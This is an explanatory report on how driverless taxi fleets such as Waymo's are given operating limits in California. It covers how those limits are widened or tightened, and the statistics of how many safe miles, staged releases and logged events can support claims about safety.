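# Using field data from autonomous fleets to set and tighten their operating limits

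## What an operating envelope is and why exposure is limited at first

An autonomous fleet is a group of self-driving vehicles that one company operates. The most familiar kind is a fleet of driverless taxis, which carry paying passengers on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. Companies start with a small number of cars in a few districts, often only at certain hours or in mild weather, while they and their regulators watch what happens. That record is then used to decide whether to widen, keep, or tighten the limits.

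Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is a convenient example because California publishes much of the paperwork behind its driverless taxi service there. In a Waymo car, an automated driving system (ADS) replaces the driver. An ADS is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within stated conditions. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise require that the technology be able to drive without a person's active control or monitoring, which excludes ordinary driver-assistance features. eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* places Waymo's cars at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. They are limited to stated conditions, whereas a Level 5 car would drive in all the conditions a human can manage.

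A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its engineers designed it for. The California Code of Regulations lists geographic area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day among these conditions. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes a very wide ODD that includes freeways, city streets, rural roads and parking lots, at every speed limit and every hour, in all rain and fog. It rules out driverless operation only when snow or ice is widespread on the road. The approved area extends into 18 counties, according to Electrek (2026).

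The operating envelope is the set of limits in force on a deployed fleet at a given time. It includes the part of the operational design domain (ODD) that the fleet may use, plus any limits on the cars' behaviour and number. It is narrower than the ODD and can change while the ODD stays the same. For example, Waymo reserves the right to restrict some or all of its cars at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather, so the envelope can be smaller on a stormy night than it was that afternoon.

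### Design, permission and the road as it is

A vehicle's design may not cover every road on its intended route. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), an engineering report by HORIBA MIRA for the UK's Department for Transport, gives the example of a vehicle designed for roundabouts with a radius between 4 and 25 metres. An operator wants to run it where the known roundabouts measure between 4 and 15 metres, which is within the design limits, but a survey of the route finds one of 3.8 metres. Someone must then either extend the design or keep the vehicle away from that roundabout.

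In HORIBA MIRA's terms, the "target operating domain" is the surveyed place where the operator intends to run the vehicle, and the "current operating domain" is whatever surrounds the vehicle at a given moment. No survey lists everything, so the vehicle can encounter conditions outside both its design and the operator's plan.

In California, the DMV "approves" an operational design domain (ODD), so the same term covers both the conditions the engineers designed for and those the state allows. Distinguishing the two is still useful because the remedies differ. If a car fails inside the domain it was designed for, the design is faulty. If the state or the company let it drive somewhere it wasn't designed for, the permission was too wide. If it met conditions that nobody foresaw, both the design and the permission need review.

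A company may also operate in a smaller area than its permit allows. In November 2025, the California DMV expanded Waymo's permitted area from the San Francisco Peninsula, San José and roughly the city of Los Angeles to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. CBS News reported in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) that Waymo had not announced a timetable for operating in the expanded area.

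Some boundaries are much easier to enforce than others. A car can check its position against a map, but the same system whose limits are in question must judge whether the fog has become too thick or whether the scene ahead is of a kind its designers never considered. Waymo designed its automated driving system to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", in practice often a safe stop, when it meets conditions outside the envelope, but this helps only if the system recognises those conditions. Koopman and Wagner (2020) count this recognition among the basic sources of uncertainty about the technology in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*.

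The operational design domain (ODD) is hard to write down. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, observe that experts usually draft it early in development and often leave it incomplete. The range of a single parameter may be obvious, but it is often almost impossible to specify in advance how parameters interact, as when the safe landing speed of an aircraft depends on weather and visibility. They propose computing the boundary afterwards from recorded operating data, and have tried this on an aviation case.

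### What can be limited

Early permits show how tight an envelope can be. One of the first commercial permits announced by the California DMV let Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, operate only during night hours ending at 6 a.m., on roads with speed limits up to 30 miles per hour, and in nothing worse than light rain and light fog. Waymo began its California driverless tests in parts of Mountain View and four neighbouring towns, an area it said it knew well because its headquarters were there (Waymo, 2018).

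Area, weather, hours and speed are the limits that change most visibly. Limits can also cover road class. California, for example, bars driverless heavy trucks from local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road lies on a direct route between depots and similar sites. An operator can also restrict manoeuvres, for instance by choosing routes that avoid left turns across oncoming traffic. HORIBA MIRA expects a vehicle to have several sets of permitted conditions and abilities, with a reduced set for bad weather or a failed component.

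Human supervision and fleet size are the last items on the list, and neither is part of the ODD itself. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, points out that an ODD describes where and under what conditions a vehicle drives, but not the scale of the service or the role of remote staff. California's rules have a similar gap. A company needs approval before it makes any of seven changes: a new level of automation, a new type of road, a rise of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed, a new area, the removal of a listed restriction, a new vehicle model, or different days or hours. Adding cars is not one of them, although the DMV can reduce the number later.

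That gap matters because fleet size governs exposure, the amount of operation in which a failure could occur. People usually measure exposure in miles, but the relevant miles depend on the kind of failure. For example, a million miles in dry weather provide no exposure to a fault that appears only in dense fog.

A human in the driver's seat further complicates the count. Waymo's trained drivers may take over whenever they see fit, and Waymo says they are more likely to do so in atypical traffic. They therefore tend to take over in the situations that would have revealed most about the automated system. For this reason, analysts prefer rider-only miles, which are driven on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle, with or without a passenger.

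### Why testing before release falls short

Serious failures are rare. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) restates the long-standing result that when the required reliability is very high, nobody can drive enough failure-free test miles to be confident of it from those miles alone.

More miles help less than one might hope because there are many kinds of rare event. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer with 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded road data to feed the simulator, and 10 million miles of road tests to check it. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has about a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the recorded data, if such events occur independently at a steady rate. If there are 50 kinds of event, each this rare, about 18 will be missing, and the deployed fleet will encounter one of those 18 about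 once every five and a half million miles. The figure of 50 is only illustrative, and a large part of the difficulty is that nobody knows the true one.

Scenario testing was meant to get round the mileage problem. A scenario is a description of a traffic situation precise enough to run as a test, so engineers can list the situations that matter and test those instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. But the number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with the number of parameters, such as lane width or the speed of a cyclist. HORIBA MIRA calculates that 20 parameters with 10 possible values each produce 10²⁰ combinations. Clever sampling reduces that number, but HORIBA MIRA warns against assuming that it can be cut by a factor of billions without losing coverage.

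By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million, but a simulator can produce only variations on what its builders put into it. The same weakness is easier to see on physical test tracks. HORIBA MIRA criticises an international standard for low-speed vehicles in which the "narrowing road" is a square step on a perfectly straight lane. A vehicle may pass that test and still have trouble with a row of badly parked vans.

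People can be licensed after a short drive with an examiner because, Koopman and Wagner argue, the examiner can rely on long experience of how people of a certain age think and learn. No comparable experience links a machine's performance on a set test to how it will behave in a new situation. The machine also keeps changing, and repeating a full road-testing campaign before every software update would hardly be practical.

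### The circular problem of release

Only large-scale operation can confirm that the fleet is safe, yet a company needs good grounds for believing it safe before operating at that scale. Koopman and Wagner call this a cyclic dependency. Waiting does not resolve it, because the missing evidence does not exist anywhere else. If the machines would crash less than the people they replace, delay also means more crashes.

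A developer usually tests as much as is practicable and forms a reasonable expectation that the fleet is safe, while acknowledging that the uncertainty is large. It then releases a few vehicles and uses their record to reduce that uncertainty. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how Bishop and colleagues formalized this kind of staged release mathematically as "confidence bootstrapping".

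Keeping a fleet small reduces the number of crashes a hidden fault is likely to cause before the company repairs it, although it does not make each mile safer. Suppose a fault causes a serious crash once in 10 million miles on average, and the company needs a month after the first crash to find and repair it. A hundred cars that each drive 150 miles a day will cover 450,000 miles in that month, so a second crash is unlikely. Five thousand such cars will cover 22.5 million miles, and the company should expect about two more crashes. However, a small fleet also takes longer to reveal the fault. The hundred cars need nearly two years to cover the 10 million miles in which one crash is expected, while the five thousand need about two weeks. Limiting the fleet's size slows the collection of evidence in the same proportion as it reduces the harm, which is why so much effort goes into learning from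 events short of a crash.

Experience from a small fleet may also not apply to new places or conditions. HORIBA MIRA would not let a company test in Greenwich and Coventry and then deploy in Milton Keynes, on a route where the system had never run. Waymo calls its technology "highly transferable to new environments", but says it still validates each new area before starting driverless service. How fast an envelope can safely grow depends heavily on how well experience transfers, which may differ between a new suburb and a first winter.

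A company might also use a small initial deployment as an excuse to release a poor system and promise to fix it later. Koopman and Wagner explicitly reject this. Their scheme requires developers to expect acceptable safety from the first day, and a developer who waits for several fatal crashes before acting violates it. But they rely mostly on a strong safety culture to hold developers to these terms, which is a weak guarantee when a company is under commercial pressure. This is why there is interest in giving outside bodies power over the envelope.

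### The loop, and who decides at each step

The developer decides what to build and when it considers the system ready. In California, the DMV then decides whether the cars may use public roads. Under the rules it adopted in April 2026, a maker of light vehicles must first complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). That total is a thousandth of the 100 million miles in the example above, so the testing can reveal crude faults but is unlikely to reveal rare ones.

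The safety case matters more. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) treats it as something the manufacturer must refine throughout the system's life. The DMV asks for a comprehensive description of the argument but does not require all of the underlying evidence.

Carrying paying passengers requires a further approval. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) came almost nine months after the DMV approved the same expansion, and it dealt with passenger matters such as unaccompanied minors. San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. The commission's staff answered that the DMV was responsible for driving safety, and that local control was a policy question for another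 proceeding.

Suppose the cars sometimes misread the hand signals of road workers at night. California requires a recorder that saves at least the 30 seconds before a collision. If a worker jumps clear and there is no collision, whether any useful data survives depends largely on what the company has chosen to keep. HORIBA MIRA wants developers to log failures that did no harm, such as never detecting a pedestrian who stayed on the pavement.

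To detect problems, the company compares the record with its safety performance indicators. Each is a measured quantity with a threshold, and a breach shows that a claim in the safety case may be false. Here the claim might be that the cars obey road workers, and the indicator might be the share of work zones in which a car ignored a worker's signal. The DMV receives periodic reports on miles, collisions, hard braking and stranded vehicles, and federal regulators collect crash reports under a Standing General Order.

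The company can keep its cars away from night-time work zones the same evening it decides to, without outside approval. The DMV can reduce the number of cars, restrict the area, road types, weather or hours in which they operate, or require a test driver again. It can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. Local emergency officials can only close an area for the duration of an incident, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

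According to HORIBA MIRA, the international standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction allows three responses to a known unsafe scenario. Engineers can fix the behaviour, permanently remove the situation from the system's scope, or argue that it occurs so rarely that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the fault amounts to a safety defect under federal law, the company must also report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and the repair becomes a recall, as happened several times in 2025 and 2026.

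The developer tests the new software on the recorded event and variations of it, and checks that the change has not broken anything else.

Who can reopen a road to the vehicles depends on who closed it. A company that restricted itself within its permit can lift the restriction on its own judgement. To go beyond the permit, a maker of light vehicles needs an updated safety case, 25,000 further test miles and the DMV's approval. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) advises manufacturers to allow time for this. If the DMV imposed the restriction, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the fault, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The rule on lifting restrictions doesn't specify a mileage or failure rate that would be sufficient.

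## How much safe operation it takes to support a claim

California's rule on lifting restrictions does not specify how many safe miles are enough. Statisticians can calculate the number once someone has chosen which event to count, the highest acceptable rate of that event and the confidence required. The number is very large for deaths, so researchers have tried to reduce it by using what engineers know about a system before it drives, or by making weaker claims about its future performance.

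### Counting miles without a crash

If serious crashes occur independently at a steady average rate of r per mile, a fleet's expected number of crashes in n miles is rn, and its chance of having none is exp(−rn). When the expected number is one, that chance is about 37 per cent, as in Koopman and Wagner's example of events that occur once per 100 million miles.

To support a claim that the true crash rate is below r per mile, a fleet has to drive far enough without a crash that a fleet with rate r would probably have had one. For 95 per cent confidence, a fleet with rate r should have at most a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without a crash. The chance of no crashes in n miles is exp(−rn). Setting this to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20, so the fleet needs about 3/r miles without a crash. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

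In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009. The human death rate includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the average rate per mile, so leaving them out lowers the rate and raises the required mileage.

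The mileage needed depends more on the choice of event than on the confidence level. A claim about deaths takes 64 million miles at 50 per cent confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, and 422 million at 99 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, a claim about reported injuries, which occur 77 times per 100 million miles, takes only about 4 million miles, and one about reported crashes, which occur 190 times, takes about 1.6 million. California's 50,000 driverless test miles fall far short of that. With no crashes, they would support a crash rate no worse than about one in 17,000 miles, while American drivers have one reported crash in about 530,000.

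Ninety-five per cent confidence here means that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would fail the test 95 per cent of the time, not that there is a 95 per cent chance the fleet is safe. Safer fleets often fail too. A fleet with half the human death rate would have at least one death within 275 million miles about 78 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of the human rate would have at least one about 26 per cent of the time.

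Once someone dies, the zero-event bound no longer applies. Kalra and Paddock give a more general formula that allows for failures. With the same benchmark, one death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two deaths raise it to about 578 million.

The relative margin of error in a fleet's estimated death rate shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths, so an analyst needs (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths to know the rate to within 20 per cent. At the human rate this takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. A safer fleet would need even more miles to reach the same precision. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles if it is in fact 20 per cent safer. Over that distance it would have about 43 deaths where human drivers would have 54, and a smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

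To support a claim with less driving, a company might count a more common event, such as disengagements, when control passes from the automated system to the safety driver. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. They found the forecasts useful for planning tests but declined to draw conclusions about safety from them. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so disengagements can fall partly because drivers miss moments when they should have taken over. Judging companies by this number would also give them a reason to reduce disengagements instead of improving safety.

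### Starting from what engineers already know

Aviation faced this difficulty long before driverless cars did. Its rules set the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight hour, which is too low to demonstrate by flying. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, explain that Western regulators therefore ask for evidence that the developers followed good practice, and not for statistical proof about software faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good practice and independent checks that include statistical testing, though usually for systems with less extreme requirements.

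The zero-event bound ignores everything engineers learned about the car before it drove its first mile. It requires 275 million miles whether or not the car has a simple, thoroughly checked emergency-braking system. With Bayesian inference, an assessor can include that knowledge in a prior, a set of probabilities for how dangerous the car might be, and revise the prior as the miles accumulate. The result is the probability that the death rate is low enough.

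Bayesian inference usually requires a prior that assigns a probability to every possible death rate, and nobody has grounds for anything so detailed. Assessors often choose a mathematically convenient curve instead. That choice would hardly matter with thousands of crashes in the data, but with none or one it can determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the part of the prior they can defend, then use the most pessimistic prior consistent with it.

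Zhao and colleagues compared this method with RAND's. Their assessor is 90 per cent confident that the cars meet an engineering target 100 times safer than human drivers. The other 10 per cent covers every death rate above the target. In the worst case, all of the 90 per cent sits exactly on the target, the highest rate that still meets it, and all of the 10 per cent sits just above the human death rate. Among cars more dangerous than human drivers, one just above the human rate is the hardest to distinguish from a good one, because a far more dangerous car would probably have killed someone early in the run.

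The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the cars are good and wants to reach 19 to 1, which is 95 per cent confidence. Each mile without a death multiplies the odds by exp(p − ε), where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the target rate. Multiplying the odds by 19/9 takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts with only 10 per cent confidence must multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. The two methods give the same mileage when the starting confidence is about 50 per cent.

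The mileage needed becomes practical for vehicles with modest requirements. Suppose one failure in 1,000 miles is tolerable, as it might be for a slow farm machine, and the assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the vehicle meets an engineering target of one in 10,000. Fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are then enough to support the tolerable rate, against about 3,000 by RAND's method. In both examples, no number of failure-free miles can support a claim of a failure rate below the engineering target, because the assessor's stated belief does not distinguish between rates below it.

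A developer makes a strong claim if it says it is 90 per cent sure, before any road evidence, that its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests basing such a belief on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The assessor would also ask how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to be sound.

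That history is only partly reassuring. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as warnings of how wrong a careful assessment can be. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. An assessor who gives weight to such cases and starts below 50 per cent will need more miles than RAND asked for.

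A death also raises the conservative assessor's mileage requirement far more than it raises RAND's. By RAND's formula, one death adds 160 million miles. For the assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence, it raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After 43 deaths, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* puts the conservative requirement at 78.9 billion miles, against RAND's 5 billion. The gap arises because, once there has been a death, the assessor's worst-case assumption is that a car meeting the target would be almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Any death is then strong evidence that the car misses the target. Zhao and colleagues chose that rate as a floor to represent unavoidable hardware failures, such as a burst tyre on a motorway. Nobody can measure the floor, but the requirement depends on it. Raising it to one in 10¹² reduces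 the requirement after one death from 1.6 billion miles to about 920 million.

A prior that is pessimistic for one question may be optimistic for another. For example, the prior that gives the lowest confidence that the death rate is below a limit does not give the highest expected death rate. An assessor who uses it to estimate the expected death rate will underestimate the danger.

### Claiming only the next stage

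All of these calculations concern the car's underlying death rate, which covers its whole future. A company deciding whether to run a hundred more cars for six months needs less evidence. Bishop and colleagues ask how likely it is that nothing will go wrong over a stated further amount of driving. If the probability is high enough, the fleet drives that amount, and if nothing goes wrong, the additional miles justify a longer stretch. This is the reasoning behind confidence bootstrapping.

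In the simplest version, the assessor supplies only the probability that the car has no fault that could cause the kind of mishap in question, and need not say how often a faulty car would fail. After n safe miles, the probability of m more safe miles is the prior probability of completing all n + m miles safely divided by the prior probability of completing the first n safely. The method then finds the failure rate for a faulty car that makes this ratio smallest.

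As an illustration, let the prior confidence that no such fault exists be 90 per cent, and let x be the chance that a faulty car would get through the n miles already driven. It would have the same chance of getting through another n, so the probability of n further safe miles is

(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x).

The minimum of this expression is 97.4 per cent, at x ≈ 0.49, so n safe miles support at least that much confidence in n more safe miles. For n/10 more miles, the exponent falls from 2 to 1.1 and the minimum rises to 99.6 per cent. For 5n more miles, the minimum is 94 per cent, the value that Bishop and colleagues report.

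The fault that poses the greatest risk over the next n miles is one that had about an even chance of appearing in the miles already driven. A more frequent fault would probably have appeared by now, and a much rarer one probably won't appear in the next stage either. The total risk over successive stages is also limited, because a car with a 90 per cent chance of having no such fault has at least a 90 per cent chance of never having the mishap the fault could cause.

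Bishop and colleagues calculated how much prior confidence an assessor needs for stages of different lengths:

| Length of next stage, as a multiple of safe driving so far | Prior needed for 90% confidence in the stage | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 72% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 0.04 | 0.9% | 7% | 53% |

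If a stage is ten times as long as the record, nearly all of the confidence has to come from the prior. An assessor can have 95 per cent confidence in a stage a fifth as long as the record, even with a prior probability of only 50 per cent that the car is free of the fault.

These stages are amounts of driving, so a growing fleet uses them up quickly. If cars join at a steady rate, total mileage grows with the square of time, and a record that justifies k times as much further driving covers √(k + 1) − 1 times as much further time. With k = 5, one safe year covers about the next year and a half for a growing fleet, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. With the same k, doubling the production rate after five safe years cuts the further period covered from 7.2 years to 5.8.

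In another example, an operator runs five vehicles for 24 months and then adds ten a month. The record from those 24 months would cover the next ten years if the fleet stayed at five, but with the new vehicles it covers ten months. If the operator instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period covered never falls below 15.4 months. An operator can therefore keep the risk within a chosen limit by controlling how fast the fleet grows.

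Few people would be 90 per cent confident that a driverless taxi has no dangerous fault, and Bishop and colleagues don't expect them to be. They think the simple version suits vehicles with narrow tasks in controlled places, such as heavy trucks in a mine. For cars on public roads, they instead use confidence that the failure rate is below some very small figure, which has almost the same effect if the stage is short. In their example, the assessor is 80 per cent confident that accidents occur no more than once in 100 million kilometres, and wants 90 per cent confidence in each stage. One test car driving 10,000 kilometres a month justifies three cars for the second month and nine for the third. Those 13 vehicle-months justify another 4.3 months with nine cars. The approximation is good for about the first 100 vehicle-months, after which the assessor needs other evidence to improve the prior,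 for example from more extensive simulation.

A single mishap proves that the car was not faultless and reduces the calculated confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues think this is right in the early days, when a serious accident would be a strong warning. However, a car that meets a target of one mishap in 100 million kilometres still has a 10 per cent chance of a mishap in the first 10 million, and an even chance by 70 million. Their method gives no guidance for the period between the early days and the point when there are enough mishaps for ordinary statistics.

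There is also an ethical problem, because 90 per cent prior confidence that the car is free of the fault leaves a one-in-ten chance that it isn't, and other road users have not agreed to share that risk. Strigini (2023) observes that people may accept "safe" to mean a low probability of accidents, but are uneasy when that probability is itself uncertain. Their unease seems reasonable when the prior comes from the company that wants to expand.

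### When every car has the same defect

A thousand cars that run the same software have the same defects, and one situation can expose a defect in all of them at once. Their miles therefore cannot all be counted as separate trials, as this section has done so far. People make most of their driving mistakes independently, so a fleet of human drivers has no close equivalent to this shared risk.

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, covers 274 million miles in five years, almost exactly RAND's figure. Its software has a defect that matters only when traffic lights fail across the whole city, which happens on average once in ten years. When they fail, each car has a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone, so about ten people die in one night. Averaged over ten years of driving, this is 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Yet the fleet has a 61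 per cent chance of getting through five years without a death, because all the deaths depend on a single event. If deaths occurred independently at the same average rate, the chance would be less than 1 per cent.

Adding cars makes the mileage even more misleading. Ten thousand cars cover the same 274 million miles in six months, and the chance that the lights stay on throughout is 95 per cent. The strength of the evidence about a defect of this kind depends on the number of years and cities in the record. A fleet that grows quickly in one city adds miles much faster than it adds years or cities.

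Bishop and colleagues consider independence a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare. That is reasonable for a handful of test cars, but much less so for thousands of cars on the same streets. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* includes a calculation that quantifies the assessor's doubt about independence. As the failure-free run grows longer, worst-case confidence rises at first, then falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures may mean only that conditions have stayed benign enough for even an unreliable system to look good. The smaller the doubt, the longer confidence rises before it falls.

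*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports a related and rather odd result, that some failures can allow confidence to grow to certainty. This is presumably because scattered failures show that the record did not come from a single stretch of benign conditions.

### Carrying evidence to new software and new places

A record of safe operation is evidence about the software that produced it, in the conditions where it ran. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving, and point out that a single test car cannot sample all the regions where a future fleet will operate. Companies also update their software often. Strictly, the count of safe miles should restart with each update, which would leave a developer that releases frequent updates with hardly any evidence.

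The obvious remedy is to argue that the new version is no worse than the old one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* calculates how many miles the new version must still drive, depending on how certain the assessor is of that argument. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million clean miles that support a death rate no worse than that of human drivers. If the assessor is certain that version B is no more dangerous, B needs no further miles. At 99 per cent certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent about 170 million. The same figures apply if the fleet keeps its software but moves from city A to city B.

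The last figure exceeds the 69 million miles that A needed starting from nothing, because the assessor's strong prior belief was about A. The assessor believes only that B is probably no worse than A, and the 20 per cent doubt allows for the possibility that A is excellent and B is dangerous. A's clean record makes this possibility more likely, so beyond a certain point, further safe miles by A increase the number that B must drive.

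Bishop and colleagues caution that with machine learning, updates that repair known faults may only make the failure rate move up and down without any clear improvement. A developer therefore has to show by testing that a repair did no harm elsewhere. How much of the mileage from before the update still counts depends largely on how strong that evidence is.

The August 2026 study *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* considers a vehicle that moves to an easier area, where adverse situations make up 9 per cent of what it meets instead of 14 per cent. The assessor is therefore 90 per cent confident that the vehicle will do no worse after the move. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area and no evidence from the old, confidence in the required failure rate is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises it to about 89.9 per cent, where it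 levels off because of the assessor's prior beliefs and the chosen limits. Further scenarios in the new area raise confidence much more.

The 25,000 miles that California requires for a wider permit provide very little evidence compared with 19 million miles. So nearly all of the argument that the cars will be as safe in the new area as in the old one has to come from the updated safety case.

### What the log has to record

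A clean log is good evidence only if a failure would have appeared in it. If the log captures a fraction d of the relevant events, supporting a claim that the event rate is below r per mile takes 3/(dr) miles without a logged event, instead of 3/r. If the log misses half of the events, a requirement of 275 million miles doubles to 550 million. A company is unlikely to miss a death, but its log may capture only a small fraction of events such as detecting a pedestrian too late, and nobody may know what that fraction is.

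A log can also record an event in too little detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* examines a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre the car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when the manoeuvre was safe, or by allowing a dangerous one. After an intervention, nobody sees what would have happened without it, so engineers have to reconstruct that from the recorded data. A coarse log might record only that the monitor failed, and not which kind of failure it was.

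Until something fails, the coarse log works as well as the detailed one. After the first failure, the two logs lead to different numbers of further correct decisions needed to restore 95 per cent confidence. With the coarse log, that number has a long-run limit of roughly 9 billion, however much had been claimed for the monitor before the failure. If the log records the type of failure and the earlier run was long enough, the number can be about 10 trillion. That calculation assumes the assessor has evidence for a minimum rate of each type of failure. If the evidence supports only a minimum for the two types combined, no number of correct decisions is enough to restore that confidence.

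The amount of safe operation required becomes infinite for much the same reason that so much more safe driving is needed after a death. The assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would never allow a dangerous manoeuvre, and if so, a single such failure proves that the monitor is not good. These figures count decisions by one component, and the study does not convert them into crashes per mile.

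The extra confidence that comes from a coarser log is unwarranted, because the monitor behaved the same way in either case. An assessor who has only the coarse log can correct for this by repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types consistent with the log and keeping the lowest result.

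## Releasing a fleet in stages and what each stage can show

A company that cannot drive hundreds of millions of miles before release can release its system in stages. It usually starts by running the software without letting it control the car. It then tests with a safety driver, offers driverless rides to employees, opens a limited public service, and finally expands to new cities and road types. At each stage, different people bear the risk and engineers learn different things.

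### Running silently beside a human driver

In shadow mode, a person drives while the automated driving system receives the sensor data and works out what it would have done. Engineers look for moments when its choice differs from the driver's. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla with first proposing this way of selecting data on mass-produced cars. A car cannot upload everything it records, so these differences help decide what to upload. Another filter is a classifier that learns what normal driving looks like and flags anything else. Developers can also train the software on the driver's decisions, as *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes.

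The software has no control while a person drives, so it adds almost no risk, and a company with many customers can collect rare situations cheaply. But the log can't show what would have happened if the software had been in control. Suppose the software would have braked hard for a plastic bag, and the human drove on. The driver behind never had to react, so nobody knows whether there would have been a collision. When the human and the software disagree, the human may be the one who was wrong, and if both miss a hazard, there is no disagreement to record.

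### Supervised testing

With a safety driver at the wheel, the software controls the car and other road users respond to what it does. The driver and everyone nearby bear the risk, which the driver's skill keeps low. Supervised miles are a poor guide to driverless ones because the crash record reflects that skill as well as the car's performance.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with a safety driver around Phoenix in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. Whenever a safety driver had taken over, the Waymo researchers used counterfactual simulation to estimate what the car would have done without the intervention.

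Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts with other road users, some as slight as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Simulations indicated that safety drivers had averted another 27, for a total of 47. In two of the 20, the driver had softened the impact. By this count, the drivers prevented 57 per cent of the contacts, and prevented or softened 62 per cent.

The safety drivers also changed which kinds of contact appeared in the record. Of 16 rear-end contacts, 14 happened on the road rather than only in simulation, because a safety driver can do little about a car approaching from behind. Only one of the 15 angled collisions, which are typical of junctions, happened on the road. Yet on comparable urban roads, angled collisions account for about a quarter of deaths and rear-end collisions for about 5 per cent. In four of the simulated collisions, another car tried to pass on the right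 while the Waymo car was slowing to turn right. The safety driver stepped in every time, so this pattern did not appear in the actual crash record.

More serious contacts were especially likely to be missing. The simulations supplied 13 of the 17 contacts in which a minor injury was reasonably likely, compared with 16 of the 30 in which no injury would be expected.

These results depend on how well Waymo modelled other people's reactions, and its proprietary models produced a single fixed response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues accept that some of the simulated collisions might never have happened, and that some interventions they judged unnecessary might have prevented a crash with a distracted driver. They also say 6.1 million miles is too few to estimate how often severe injuries would occur.

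The 65,000 driverless miles were too few to show whether the simulations were right. They included one contact, when another car hit a Waymo car from behind. At the combined rate of actual and simulated contacts from supervised driving, the expected number over that distance was about 0.5, which gives a 39 per cent chance of at least one.

Safety drivers also differ from ordinary motorists. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them and watched them for drowsiness, and their only task was to monitor the car and the road. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), test drivers in California took control an average of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds after an alert, while an ordinary driver takes about 1.13 seconds to brake.

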